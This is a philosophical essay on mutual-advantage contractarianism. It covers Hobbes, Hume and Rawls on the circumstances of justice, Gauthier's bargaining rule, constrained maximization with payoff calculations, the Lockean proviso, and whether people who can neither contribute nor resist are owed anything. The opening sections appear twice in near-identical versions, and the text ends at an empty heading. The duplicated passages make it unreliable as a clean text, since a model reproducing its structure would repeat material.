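# Mutual-advantage contractarianism and people who can neither contribute nor resist

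## Justice as an agreement that benefits everyone who makes it

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those that make each party better off than they would be without an agreement, and that each party follows for that reason. It belongs to social contract theory, which traces moral rules, or the authority of governments, to an agreement among the people who live under them. Contractarianism is the branch of social contract theory that starts from self-interest. It began with Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), and David Gauthier gave it its most exact form in *Morals by agreement* (1986).

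In a place with no rule against theft, each person is free to take what others have, but nobody can safely store grain or leave a tool in a field. Each person loses more from others' freedom to steal than they gain from their own, so a rule against theft that everybody kept would leave each of them better off by their own standards. Each therefore has a selfish reason to accept the rule, provided the others accept it too. This reasoning doesn't require anyone to care about anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians leave such concern out on purpose, to show that it would be rational to be moral even without it. Gauthier in particular wanted to answer the sceptic who asks why he should be moral at all.

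The word "agreement" needs some care, because most contractarians do not believe that a meeting ever took place. David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), traced the rules of property to conventions, which he thought were like agreements although nobody had promised anything. Sugden, an economist who works in Hume's tradition, restates the idea with game theory. A rule is a convention in this sense when everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, everyone prefers to follow it if the others do, and everyone prefers life under it to life with no rule. Such a rule can spread slowly, as people learn how inconvenient it is to break it. (Hume fits the contractarian mould only partly. He thought self-interest explained how rules of justice begin, and sympathy explained why people come to regard them as moral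 duties.)

Later contractarians mostly treat the contract as hypothetical. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier's answer is that the imagined contract is a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires of people who could gain by agreeing, and that it does not bind anyone by itself.

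### Hobbes: why the strong need peace

It is easy to see why weak people would want rules. Hobbes's contribution was an argument that strong people want them too.

Hobbes admits that some men are plainly stronger or quicker than others. But he thinks these differences matter less than they seem to, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. Men are equal in the sense that they are equally vulnerable. Hobbes also claims that their minds are equal, and he offers a joke as evidence, saying that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than that every man is content with his share, and every man is content with his own wisdom.

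At first this equality makes things worse. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something only one can have become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to join forces and take it, and perhaps his life or liberty too. His safest course is to strike first and keep subduing others until he sees nobody left who could threaten him. Even someone content with a modest share has to do this, since people who only defend themselves do not last long when others are expanding. The result is a war of every man against every man. By "war" Hobbes means a standing readiness to fight, even when there are no battles, much as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. In this condition nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping what the work brings in.

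According to Hobbes, three passions incline people to peace: fear of death, desire for the things that make life comfortable, and hope of getting those things by work. They can work out the terms by reason. A man should be willing to give up his unlimited freedom of action "when others are so too", and should be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse, he has no reason to give up that freedom, since he would only be making himself their prey. Hobbes defines a contract as the mutual transferring of right, and holds that nobody transfers a right except for some good he expects for himself.

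A person would still do best if everyone else kept the rules and he broke them when it suited him. Hobbes's solution was a ruler strong enough to make everyone afraid to break the rules, while Gauthier looked for a reason to keep agreements even without a ruler to enforce them.

Hobbes's case for peace relies on the factual claim that people are roughly equal in their power to kill one another, whether alone or in alliance. Suppose one man could defeat every rival and every coalition of rivals, and had nothing to fear from their plots even while he slept. He might still want peace for the sake of trade, but fear of death, the first passion on Hobbes's list, would give him no reason to accept limits. The claim of equality can be true of some populations and false of others.

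### The circumstances of justice

Philosophers have tried to state the general conditions under which rules of justice are both possible and needed. They call these the circumstances of justice.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume identified the conditions that make justice useful by imagining them away one at a time. If nature supplied more than anyone could want, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody now claims to own the air. Property would also be pointless if each person cared for every other as much as for himself, and Hume thought close families already come near to this. At the other extreme, after a shipwreck or in a starving city under siege, people grab what keeps them alive, and Hume did not think they did wrong. Similarly, a decent man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with any sword he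 can seize, whoever owns it. Justice is useful only between these extremes, where people are partial to themselves but can learn to behave better, and where few goods are freely available but people can produce more by working. Hume's earlier list in the *Treatise*, which Libertarianism.org reprints under the title *Justice and Property*, is much the same: people are selfish and only partly generous, while possessions are scarce and easy for others to carry off.

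Neither of these lists includes equality of power. Hume introduces it a few paragraphs after his summary in the *Enquiry*, where he discusses imaginary creatures too weak to resist us and remarks that society "supposes a degree of equality".

In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, the 1971 book that revived social contract theory, John Rawls (1999) divides the circumstances of justice into objective and subjective ones. The objective circumstances are that many people live at the same time in the same territory, that resources are moderately scarce, and that people are roughly similar in physical and mental powers, or at least similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can block anyone's plans by joining forces, which is close to Hobbes's claim. The subjective circumstances are that people's needs and interests fit together well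 enough for cooperation, but people also have different plans of life, make conflicting claims on the available resources, and reason imperfectly.

Rawls says that his summary adds nothing essential to Hume's discussion. That is defensible if one counts Hume's passage on weak creatures, but misleading about Hume's lists. Rawls is also a little inconsistent about equality. When he reduces the circumstances of justice to one sentence, he keeps conflicting claims and moderate scarcity but omits equality.

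The discrepancy matters because, if rough equality is a condition of justice, a large enough shift in power could end justice between two groups, even if nobody's character changed and resources stayed just as scarce. Some philosophers deny that it is a condition. Chrisoula Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, argues that rules restraining what people may take can benefit all sides even where power is very unequal. Peter Vanderschraaf (2006), in *The circumstances of justice*, goes further and argues that the conditions in the standard account, which he says contemporary political philosophers accept almost unanimously, are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. I think Andreou is right that a strong party and a weak one can both gain from a deal, but the argument applies only where both sides do gain.

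## Justice as an agreement that benefits everyone who makes it

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those that make each party better off than they would be without an agreement, and that each party follows for that reason. The view belongs to social contract theory, a family of theories that trace moral rules, or the authority of governments, to an agreement among the people who live under them. Contractarianism is the branch that starts from self-interest. Thomas Hobbes began it in *Leviathan* (1651), and David Gauthier gave it its most exact form in *Morals by agreement* (1986).

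Imagine a place with no rule against theft. Each person gains something from being free to take what others have, but loses much more from others having the same freedom, since nobody can safely store grain or leave a tool in a field. If everybody kept a rule against theft, each person would be better off by their own standards. Each therefore has a selfish reason to accept the rule, provided the others accept it too, even if nobody cares about anyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, contractarians leave out concern for others on purpose, to show that it would be rational to be moral even without it. Gauthier in particular wanted to answer the sceptic who asks why he should be moral at all.

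The word "agreement" needs some care, because most contractarians do not believe that a meeting ever took place. David Hume, in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), traced the rules of property to conventions, which he thought were like agreements although nobody had promised anything. Sugden, an economist who works in Hume's tradition, restates the idea with game theory. A rule is a convention in this sense when everyone follows it, everyone expects the others to follow it, everyone prefers to follow it if the others do, and everyone prefers life under it to life with no rule. Such a rule can spread slowly, as people learn how inconvenient it is to break it. (Hume fits the contractarian mould only partly. He thought self-interest explained how rules of justice begin, and sympathy explained why people come to regard them as moral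 duties.)

Later contractarians mostly treat the contract as hypothetical. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gauthier answers that the imagined contract is a thought experiment for finding out what rationality requires of people who could gain by agreeing, and that it does not bind anyone by itself.

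### Why the strong need peace

It is easy to see why weak people would want rules. Hobbes argued that strong people have reason to want them too.

Hobbes admits that some men are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he thinks these differences matter less than they seem to, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Men are therefore equal in their vulnerability to one another. Hobbes also claims that their minds are equal. He argues, half-jokingly, that every man is content with his own wisdom, and that there is no better sign of an equal distribution than every man being content with his share.

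At first this equality makes things worse. People of equal ability have equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing, and cannot both have it, become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house must expect others to join forces and take it, perhaps along with his life or liberty. His safest course is to strike first and keep subduing others until he sees no one left who could endanger him. Even someone who would be content with modest power has to do this, because people who only defend themselves do not last long when others are expanding theirs. The result is what Hobbes calls a war of every man against every man, by which he means a standing readiness to fight, even when no one is fighting. Nobody farms, builds or trades, because nobody can count on keeping what the work brings in.

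People want to leave Hobbes's state of nature because they fear death, desire the things that make life comfortable, and hope to get those things by work. They can work out the terms by reason. A man should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his unlimited freedom of action and be content with as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others refuse to give up their freedom, he has no reason to give up his own, since he would only be making himself their prey. Hobbes defines a contract as the mutual transferring of right, and holds that nobody transfers a right except for some good he expects for himself.

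A person would still do best if everyone else kept the rules and he broke them when it suited him. Hobbes's remedy was a ruler powerful enough to make everyone obey out of fear, whereas Gauthier looked for a reason to keep agreements even without a ruler to enforce them.

Hobbes's case for peace depends on the factual claim that people are equal enough in strength, alone or in alliance, to threaten one another's lives. Suppose one man could defeat every rival and every coalition of rivals, and was safe from their plots even while he slept. He might still want peace for the sake of trade, but fear of death, the first passion on Hobbes's list, would give him no reason to accept limits. Because the claim is about human bodies and alliances, it can hold for some populations and not others.

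### The circumstances of justice

Philosophers have tried to state the general background conditions under which rules of justice are both possible and needed. They call these conditions the circumstances of justice.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume identified the conditions that make justice useful by imagining them away one at a time. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would divide goods into mine and yours, just as nobody claims to own the air. Property would also be pointless if each person cared for every other as much as for himself, and Hume thought that families come near to this. After a shipwreck or in a starving city under siege, people grab what keeps them alive, and Hume did not think they did wrong. Similarly, a decent man who falls among ruffians has to arm himself with whatever sword he can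 seize, whoever owns it. Justice is useful only between these extremes, where people are partial to themselves but can learn to behave better, and where nature gives little freely but rewards labour. Hume's earlier list in the *Treatise*, which Libertarianism.org reprints under the title *Justice and Property*, is much the same: people are selfish and only partly generous, and possessions are scarce and easy for others to carry off.

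Neither of these lists includes equality of power. Hume introduces it separately, a few paragraphs after his summary in the *Enquiry*, in a passage about imaginary creatures too weak to resist us. He remarks there that society "supposes a degree of equality".

John Rawls (1999) includes rough equality of power in his list of the circumstances of justice in *A Theory of Justice*, the revised edition of a 1971 book that revived social contract theory. The objective circumstances are that many people live at the same time in the same territory, that resources are moderately scarce, and that people have roughly similar physical and mental powers, or at least similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Everyone is open to attack, and the united force of others can block anyone's plans, which is close to Hobbes's claim. The subjective circumstances are that people's needs and interests fit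 together well enough for cooperation, but people also have different plans of life, make conflicting claims on the available resources, and reason imperfectly.

Rawls writes that his summary of the circumstances of justice adds nothing essential to Hume's discussion. That is defensible if one counts Hume's passage on weak creatures, but it is misleading about Hume's lists. Rawls is also slightly inconsistent about equality. When he reduces the circumstances to one sentence, he keeps conflicting claims and moderate scarcity but omits equality.

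If rough equality of power is a condition of justice, then a large enough shift in power could end justice between two groups, even if nobody's character changed and resources stayed just as scarce. Some philosophers deny that it is a condition. Chrisoula Andreou (2017), in *Advantage, Restraint, and the Circumstances of Justice*, argues that rules about who is entitled to what can benefit all sides even without rough equality of power. Peter Vanderschraaf (2006), in *The circumstances of justice*, goes further. He writes that contemporary political philosophers accept the standard account almost unanimously, but that its conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. Andreou's claim is plausible, since a strong party and a weak one can both gain from a deal, though the strong party does have to gain something.

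### What there is to divide

Two terms from bargaining theory make "gain" precise. A party's non-agreement point is what it gets if the parties reach no agreement. The cooperative surplus is what the parties produce together beyond the total of their non-agreement points. Suppose A and B produce 10 each when they work alone and 60 in total when they work together. Each party's non-agreement point is then 10, and the surplus is 60 − (10 + 10) = 40.

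Any division of the 60 that gives each of them more than 10 makes both better off, whether the split is 49 to 11 or 11 to 49. For this reason Rawls describes society as a venture for mutual advantage in which interests both coincide and conflict, because everyone wants the 60 to exist and each wants the larger share. Mutual advantage alone does not determine which division to choose, so a contractarian needs a further rule. Gauthier's rule, minimax relative concession, keeps the largest proportional sacrifice by any bargainer as small as possible.

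The non-agreement point can matter as much as the rule for dividing the surplus. If A and B each start with 10 and halve the surplus of 40, each ends up with 30. But suppose that, failing an agreement, A could raid B's store and carry off 6. The non-agreement point becomes 16 for A and 4 for B, and halving the same surplus now gives A 36 and B 24. A gains 6 from being able to raid B, without ever doing so. Rawls refuses to count "to each according to his threat advantage" as a conception of justice, because people accept principles of justice to avoid settling things by force and cunning.

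It is also hard to say what people would have without any rules. As Sugden reads Vanderschraaf's later book *Strategic Justice* (2018), this baseline is a free-for-all in which people show no restraint, not even out of prudence. The worse the baseline, the more arrangements count as an improvement on it. Hobbes's was bad enough to justify handing over one's rights to an absolute sovereign, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a sufficiently bad baseline can lead contractarians to legitimate totalitarian rule.

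### Why keep the agreement?

Suppose A and B have settled on 30 each, and A then becomes much stronger. Why should A stick to the terms?

Mutual-advantage contractarianism holds that a person should comply with an agreement because complying still serves them better than the alternatives. If that stops being true, they lose this reason to comply. In *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, Kai Nielsen (1994) quotes the political philosopher Brian Barry, who says that people whose power is out of proportion to their share have an incentive to upset the agreement. Terms that rest on self-interest therefore have to match bargaining power, at least roughly, if they are to last.

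Contractualism, the other branch of the social contract tradition, runs from Immanuel Kant to the contemporary philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists ask which rules one could justify to each person as an equal. They hold that A should comply because what happens to B matters in itself, and as much as what happens to A. Now that A is stronger, A may be tempted to reopen the deal, but greater strength is not a reason that could justify this to B.

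The people in Rawls's imagined contract also look after their own interests, but he places them behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows their own class, talents, strength or aims. They cannot threaten to hold out for better terms because they don't know which terms would favour them. Rawls removes bargaining power in this way because he thinks the parties must meet as equals if the result is to be fair, which is a contractualist reason. Contractarians such as Gauthier, by contrast, let the parties know exactly who they are. Nielsen reports that Barry and the philosopher Will Kymlicka criticise Rawls for mixing two incompatible traditions. Nielsen himself thinks mutual advantage provides prudential reasons for behaving justly, but is not a rival account of justice.

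### Two reasons for making terms

For a contractarian, then, A's reason to make terms with B must come from something B can do for or to A. The libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, writes that we accept morality "first because we are vulnerable to the depredations of others", and second because everyone can benefit from cooperation. According to the same entry, contractarians who emphasize fear tend to arrive at the libertarians' minimal state, while those who emphasize cooperation have room for reciprocity and a more supportive government.

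A person's usefulness and power to harm others can both be reasons to bargain with them, and the two often go together, but they need not. The strong have to reckon with Hobbes's plotter even if he has nothing to offer. A doctor who would never harm anyone can ask for good terms because her patients need her skill, as long as she can withhold it. If somebody could force her to work, her usefulness would be a reason to keep her alive and working, but not to bargain with her.

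A third person, C, now joins A and B in the example. C produces nothing alone, and the total stays at 60 when C joins. C also cannot raid their stores, spoil their work or find allies who would. If A and B give C 5 to live on, they have 55 left to share and get nothing in return. What, if anything, does justice require them to do for C?

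## Gauthier's theory: how rational bargainers divide what they produce together

On Gauthier's theory, whether A and B owe C anything depends on whether C could have been a party to a bargain between rational people. *Morals by agreement* explains how such people would divide what they produce together, why each would keep to that division, and what each may bring to the bargain.

Gauthier starts with a situation that needs no bargain, a perfectly competitive market in which every good is private, nobody's dealings affect outsiders, and everyone knows the prices. Economic theory shows that self-interested trading in such a market leads to a Pareto-optimal outcome, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. Gauthier calls this market a "morally free zone", and the thesis *Morals by Convention* compares the people in it to Robinson Crusoe, who has no use for a moral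 code on his island. Gauthier doesn't claim that real life looks much like this.

In his lecture *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) describes ten people who can each pay $5 for one unit of a public good. Each unit gives every one of them a $1 benefit. If all ten pay, each gets $10 of benefit for $5. But a person who doesn't pay saves $5 and loses only the $1 benefit from his own unit, so he comes out $4 ahead whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays, and each ends up $5 worse off than if all had paid. For Gauthier, morality is the restraint that rational people would agree to in situations like this one.

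### Dividing the surplus

People can usually cooperate in many different ways, and each way suits some of them better than others. Gauthier treats the choice among them as a bargaining problem. He imagines the bargain taking place before any society exists, so that everyone brings only natural assets to it and nobody can exploit a privilege they owe to existing institutions. Each person also bargains through an ideally rational version of themselves, so nobody gains by being a better haggler.

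Svejda (2010), in *Irrelevance and Evaluation*, objects that a person imagined without any society or prior morality would be so foreign to us that her choices have no bearing on what we should do. Gauthier can answer that if the bargainers kept their social positions, their agreement would reproduce whatever advantages people already hold. That is a good reason to abstract from those positions, but it doesn't show why actual people should care what the bargainers would agree to.

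Each bargainer opens with the highest claim they could make without driving the others away. B, who makes 10 alone, will not cooperate for less, so A's highest claim on their joint 60 is 50, and B's is 50 for the same reason. The two claims add up to 100 and there are only 60 to share, so they have to give something up. Gauthier measures how much each gives up as a proportion of what that person stood to gain:

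relative concession = (highest claim − share received) / (highest claim − non-agreement point)

A bargainer's relative concession is 0 if they get their whole claim and 1 if they get no more than they would have had alone. The principle of minimax relative concession selects the division in which the largest relative concession is as small as possible.

| A gets | B gets | A's relative concession | B's relative concession | Larger of the two |
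| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 | 11 | 1/40 | 39/40 | 39/40 |
| 40 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 30 | 30 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A and B should settle on 30 each, because any other division would raise someone's concession above one half. If they could make only 24 together, each could claim at most 14, and the rule would give them 12 each, since (14 − 12) / (14 − 10) is again one half. If they could make only 20 together, neither could claim more than the 10 they already have, so the denominator would be zero and they would have nothing to agree on.

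When the parties are sharing money, minimax relative concession halves the surplus. Its results are less obvious when the parties can't transfer benefits to each other. Suppose A and B have a month to work together. A month on A's favourite project would be worth 80 to A and nothing to B, while a month on B's favourite would be worth 20 to B and nothing to A. The rule splits the month in half, so that A gains 40, B gains 10, and each concedes half of their possible gain. Equal gains would require spending a fifth of the month on A's project and the rest on B's, which would be worth 16 to each. But A would then give up 64 out of a possible 80, a relative concession of 0.8, while B would give up only 4 out of 20, or 0.2. The rule compares each person's gain with that person's own best case, so Gauthier doesn't have to say whether A's 40 is more satisfaction than B's 10.

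Gauthier argues that self-interested people should accept this rule in particular because they are equally rational. Everyone wants the best terms they can get and knows that the others do too. A rational person therefore can't expect others to accept terms worse than the worst she would accept herself. If A insists on 40, he is asking B to make a concession of three quarters while refusing to make one of more than a quarter himself, and he has no reason to think B is more willing to give way than he is.

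The argument is weakest in its step from equal rationality to equal concessions. Suppose A has a full larder and B has two days' food. B may be just as rational as A and still settle for 15, because B can't hold out as long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites John Thrasher's objection that symmetry between the parties is a substantive assumption, which contractarians can't derive from rationality alone, and Johanna Thoma's defence of such assumptions. Thrasher's objection seems stronger, because Gauthier gets an even division partly by removing some of what makes real bargains uneven.

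### The limit on claims

Gauthier holds that nobody may claim any part of the surplus that they do not help to produce. He needs this restriction because the others would prefer to leave out anyone who claimed more.

Suppose a fourth person, D, makes 5 alone, and the total rises from 60 to 75 when D joins A and B. Suppose also that cooperation produces no surplus unless both A and B take part. The surplus with all three is 75 − (10 + 10 + 5) = 50. If all three could claim all of it, each would gain a third, or about 16.7. A and B would then have about 26.7 each, less than the 30 they had without D, so they would shut D out.

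With the restriction, D can claim only the 15 that D's arrival adds. D could have made 5 of that alone, so D's highest possible gain is 10, while A and B can still each claim a gain of 50. Equal relative concessions now give each of the three five elevenths of the gain they could claim. D ends up with about 9.5 and A and B with about 32.7 each, so all three are better off than if D had not joined. C's arrival adds nothing to the total, so under the same restriction C can claim nothing.

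Gauthier's theory requires an estimate of what each person would have had without the others. Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, contrasts Gauthier with Rawls, who thinks it makes no sense to estimate how much better off people are than they would have been outside society and then adjust their benefits accordingly. This objection has little force in the case of two farmers with neighbouring fields, but much more in the case of a surgeon, whose skill comes from other people's teaching and is worth very little without hospitals and patients.

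### Why keep the agreement

Once A and B have agreed on 30 each, either might do better by cheating while the other keeps the agreement. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does best by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. In 1967 Gauthier wrote that considerations of advantage could not justify accepting a real disadvantage, and that nobody could therefore have a purely self-interested reason to be moral, but by 1983 he thought he had been wrong.

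Gauthier came to think that he should have been comparing dispositions instead of single choices. A straightforward maximizer always takes whichever option is best for him, given what he expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when cheating them would benefit her more, and defects against everyone else. If people can tell which kind of person they are dealing with, constrained maximizers will cooperate with one another and refuse to cooperate with straightforward maximizers, who will therefore have worse opportunities, even though they make the most of each one.

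This argument doesn't rely on reputation. Gauthier applies it to someone who knows she will face such a choice only once in her life. If her partner can read her disposition, it affects how he treats her on that one occasion.

Gauthier calls people "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but sometimes make mistakes. Constrained maximization is then advantageous only if these mistakes are rare enough, and one can calculate how rare they must be.

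Let the payoffs be 1 for cheating someone who cooperates, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximizer exploits a constrained one.

A constrained maximizer gets 1/3 by default. With probability r × p she meets another of her kind and they recognise each other, which raises her payoff by 1/3. With probability (1 − r) × q she meets a straightforward maximizer who exploits her, which lowers it by 1/3. Her expected payoff is therefore

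1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer also gets 1/3 by default. With probability r × q he meets a constrained maximizer and exploits her, which raises his payoff by 2/3. He can expect

1/3 + 2rq/3.

Her payoff is higher than his when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to

p/q > (1 + r)/r.

If half the population are constrained maximizers, they do better than straightforward maximizers only when p/q exceeds 3, where p is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other when they meet and q is the chance that a constrained maximizer is exploited when meeting a straightforward one. Suppose p is 60%. If q is 10%, a constrained maximizer can expect a payoff of about 0.42 and a straightforward maximizer about 0.37. If q is 30%, the figures are about 0.38 and 0.43, so straightforward maximizers do better. The two do equally well when q is 20%.

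The required ratio also depends on how common constrained maximizers are. It is close to 2 when nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer and 11 when only a tenth of the population are. In a population of straightforward maximizers, a lone constrained maximizer has nobody to cooperate with and can only lose. A population of constrained maximizers can therefore sustain itself if its members read one another well enough, and a population of straightforward maximizers can also sustain itself.

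Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, raises a related objection. He first improves Gauthier's model by allowing for accidental exploitation, then argues that even the improved argument works only for a single rational actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. This is a serious limitation because, if everybody chooses a disposition at the same time, r depends on their choices and nobody can treat it as fixed. Gauthier's argument gives each person a good reason to join an existing cooperative society, but it does less to explain how rational egoists would have created one.

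The required p/q also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation yields only 0.4 instead of 2/3 and everything else stays the same, with half the population constrained, p/q has to exceed 15 instead of 3. Keeping agreements is therefore easiest to justify where cooperation produces a lot. The uncomfortable consequence is that the less a person gains from cooperating with others, the better everyone must be at reading character before restraint towards that person is rational.

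An egoist might reply that he should only pretend to be a constrained maximizer, or conditional cooperator. Gauthier accepts that pretence could sometimes be the best policy, but denies that it always is, because other people may be too good at detecting it or the strain may be too great. He describes the decision to become a conditional cooperator as the egoist's last act as an egoist. Gauthier's answer is fair, but it makes the case for morality depend on how well people can deceive others.

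Jean Hampton raised a deeper problem about compliance, which is that whatever makes the contract necessary seems to prevent it from working. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she asked what makes Hobbes's state of nature so bad. If the cause is people's greed and fear, they will be just as greedy and fearful after they make a contract. If the cause is that rational people break agreements whenever they benefit from doing so, they will break the contract too.

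Hampton aimed this dilemma at Hobbes, but Gauthier faces a version of it. He answers that people who see how much they lose through egoism can change their disposition, and that they then reason about agreements differently. This escapes the dilemma if people can change themselves in this way. But critics can still dispute whether it is rational to keep an agreement when one would gain by breaking it. Gauthier thinks that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that was rational to adopt. A critic can grant that the disposition is worth having and still say that it sometimes makes people act irrationally. A reputation for a violent temper, for example, might be useful even if violent outbursts are sometimes irrational.

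A constrained maximizer also needs a rule for which agreements to keep. B would be better off with 11 than with 10, so a B who kept any agreement that beat working alone would accept a split of 49 to 11. Gauthier instead recommends "narrow compliance", which means cooperating only on terms that are close to fair. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a problem in his definition of this disposition, and Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, offers a "friendly amendment" to solve it. Narrow compliance might work for B because A needs B's cooperation. If B turns down the 11, B loses 1 and A loses 39, so A has a strong reason to offer more.

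### The Lockean proviso

Minimax relative concession divides only the surplus, so people keep whatever they bring to the bargain. In the earlier example, that made A's ability to raid B's store worth 6 to A. The economist James Buchanan starts the bargain from wherever people end up when they don't cooperate, which would let A keep that advantage. John Harsanyi, a game theorist, starts it from the threat point, where each party does its worst to the other. Gauthier rejects both starting points and rules out any gain a person has made by worsening others' situation.

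He calls this rule the proviso. It descends from John Locke's condition that anyone who takes land or goods from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others, which Gauthier adapts from a modern interpretation by the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. In the wording that Lehning quotes, it prohibits "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another". (Gauthier allows an exception for people who could not otherwise avoid worsening their own position.)

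Gauthier determines whether A has worsened B's situation by comparing it with what B could have expected if A had not been there at all. If A pushes B into a river, B is worse off than in A's absence, so A has worsened B's situation. If B falls in and A walks past, B is no worse off than in A's absence. A has only failed to improve B's situation, which the proviso permits.

From this starting point Gauthier derives a set of rights that people hold before they bargain. Each person has an exclusive right to use their own body and abilities, because they could have used these if nobody else were around. If A uses up the fruits of B's work, A owes B full compensation, meaning enough to leave B with no net loss, but not the higher price that B might have charged in a market. Exclusive ownership of land is also acceptable, as long as it leaves everyone at least as well off as common use did. These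 rights do not make people equal. Those with greater talents bring more to the bargain, and Gauthier thinks it would be wrong to ignore this.

Gauthier's argument for removing coerced gains includes a story about masters and slaves. The masters live off the slaves' labour, but forcing people to work is expensive for them and painful for the slaves. One master notices that both sides would gain if the slaves carried on serving voluntarily and the masters gave up their whips. The two groups make this bargain. Gauthier then asks whether the former slaves, once free, have any reason to keep it.

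Suppose the slaves' work yields 100. The masters take 90 and spend 30 of it on guards, which leaves them with 60. The slaves keep 10, but the beatings do them harm equivalent to 10, so they are effectively at zero. Ending the coercion would save the masters 30 and spare the slaves harm worth 10, a surplus of 40. If they split it equally, the masters get 80 and the slaves 20. Both groups gain, and the division follows Gauthier's own rule for sharing a surplus. But 20 was attractive to the slaves only because of the threat of coercion. Once the guards are gone, so is the threat, and the former slaves can stop handing over the 80 and keep all 100.

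So a bargain that starts from coerced gains will not last once the coercion ends. If the parties want terms that everyone will follow voluntarily, they have to start from what each would have had without the coercion. In the numerical example, the masters would then bring nothing to the bargain, and the former slaves would not owe them anything.

Critics have doubted that Gauthier is entitled to assume the proviso. Peter Vanderschraaf objects that it brings in morality at the start, when the bargain was supposed to produce morality out of self-interest. Lehning similarly objects that nobody in Gauthier's theory agrees to these starting rights, and he quotes Gauthier's statement that rights are the starting point for agreement and not its outcome. Lehning would prefer two agreements, the first to settle what rights people have and the second to divide the surplus.

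Lehning's proposal probably wouldn't help, because an agreement about starting rights would need its own non-agreement point, and people would have to decide whether coerced gains counted there. Gauthier's better defence is the argument about compliance. He can say that he excludes coerced gains because rational victims won't keep agreements that preserve those gains, whether or not anyone thinks they were unjust.

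That defence succeeds against masters who want willing workers and can't easily go back to using force, but it is not much help against masters who can keep a few cheap guards in reserve. Fear would then give the slaves a reason to keep handing over the 80, and the masters would not need their willing compliance. Gauthier could fairly reply that this is coercion and has nothing to do with justice, but that would not give the masters a self-interested reason to stop. In Lehning's summary of the theory, the prospect of mutual advantage brings rights into play. Gauthier writes that nobody may take advantage of other persons, but then narrows this to "any other co-operator". The proviso protects people whose voluntary cooperation somebody wants, and it is much less clear that it protects anybody else.

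### The 2013 revision

Gauthier revised the theory in *Twenty-Five On* (2013), an article marking the book's twenty-fifth anniversary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he no longer thought that grounding morality in rationality was a bargaining problem, and he stopped describing the parties as maximizers, constrained or otherwise. They are now Pareto-optimizers, who look for a Pareto-optimal outcome because they think it irrational to forgo available benefits of cooperation.

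A new rule, maximin proportionate gain, selects among these outcomes. A party's cooperative minimum is its payoff if it receives none of the benefits of cooperation, and its cooperative maximum is its payoff if it receives all of them. Its proportionate gain is its actual gain divided by the difference between the two. The parties should choose the outcome in which the smallest proportionate gain is as large as possible.

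For A and B the minimum is 10 and the maximum is 50. If each gets 30, each has a proportionate gain of (30 − 10) / (50 − 10), or one half, and any other division leaves one of them with less. Gauthier's 1986 rule, minimax relative concession, gives the same division because, if the minimum is the non-agreement point and the maximum is the highest claim, a person's proportionate gain is 1 minus their relative concession. Gauthier had already noted in the book that one could restate it as a rule to maximize the smallest relative benefit.

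Gauthier's justification has changed much more than his arithmetic. In 1986 he accepted the egoist's idea of rationality and tried to show that it led to morality, which is why he needed the calculation with p and q. In 2013 he proposed a different idea of rationality, on which cooperating for mutual benefit is already rational. This avoids Hampton's problem about compliance, because the parties were never people who would break an agreement whenever they could gain by it. But it also gives up the ambition of the original argument, because an egoist who is told that rational people are Pareto-optimizers can answer that he has no wish to be rational in that sense.

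The new rule also doesn't determine who counts as a party. If A and B share the 60 between themselves, the outcome is Pareto-optimal, because nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Giving C a share would be just as Pareto-optimal. If C counted as a party with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 40, maximin proportionate gain would give each of the three a third of the surplus, leaving A and B with 23.3 each and C with 13.3. But Gauthier's revised theory adds no motive beyond self-interest. A and B would each lose 6.7 by counting C as a party and gain nothing in return, so they have no more reason to do it than they had in 1986.

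## Who is left out, and why

If C can neither contribute nor resist, A and B gain nothing by including C in their bargain, so C gets nothing under Gauthier's rules. More than two centuries earlier, Hume imagined a whole species in much the same position.

### Hume's powerless creatures

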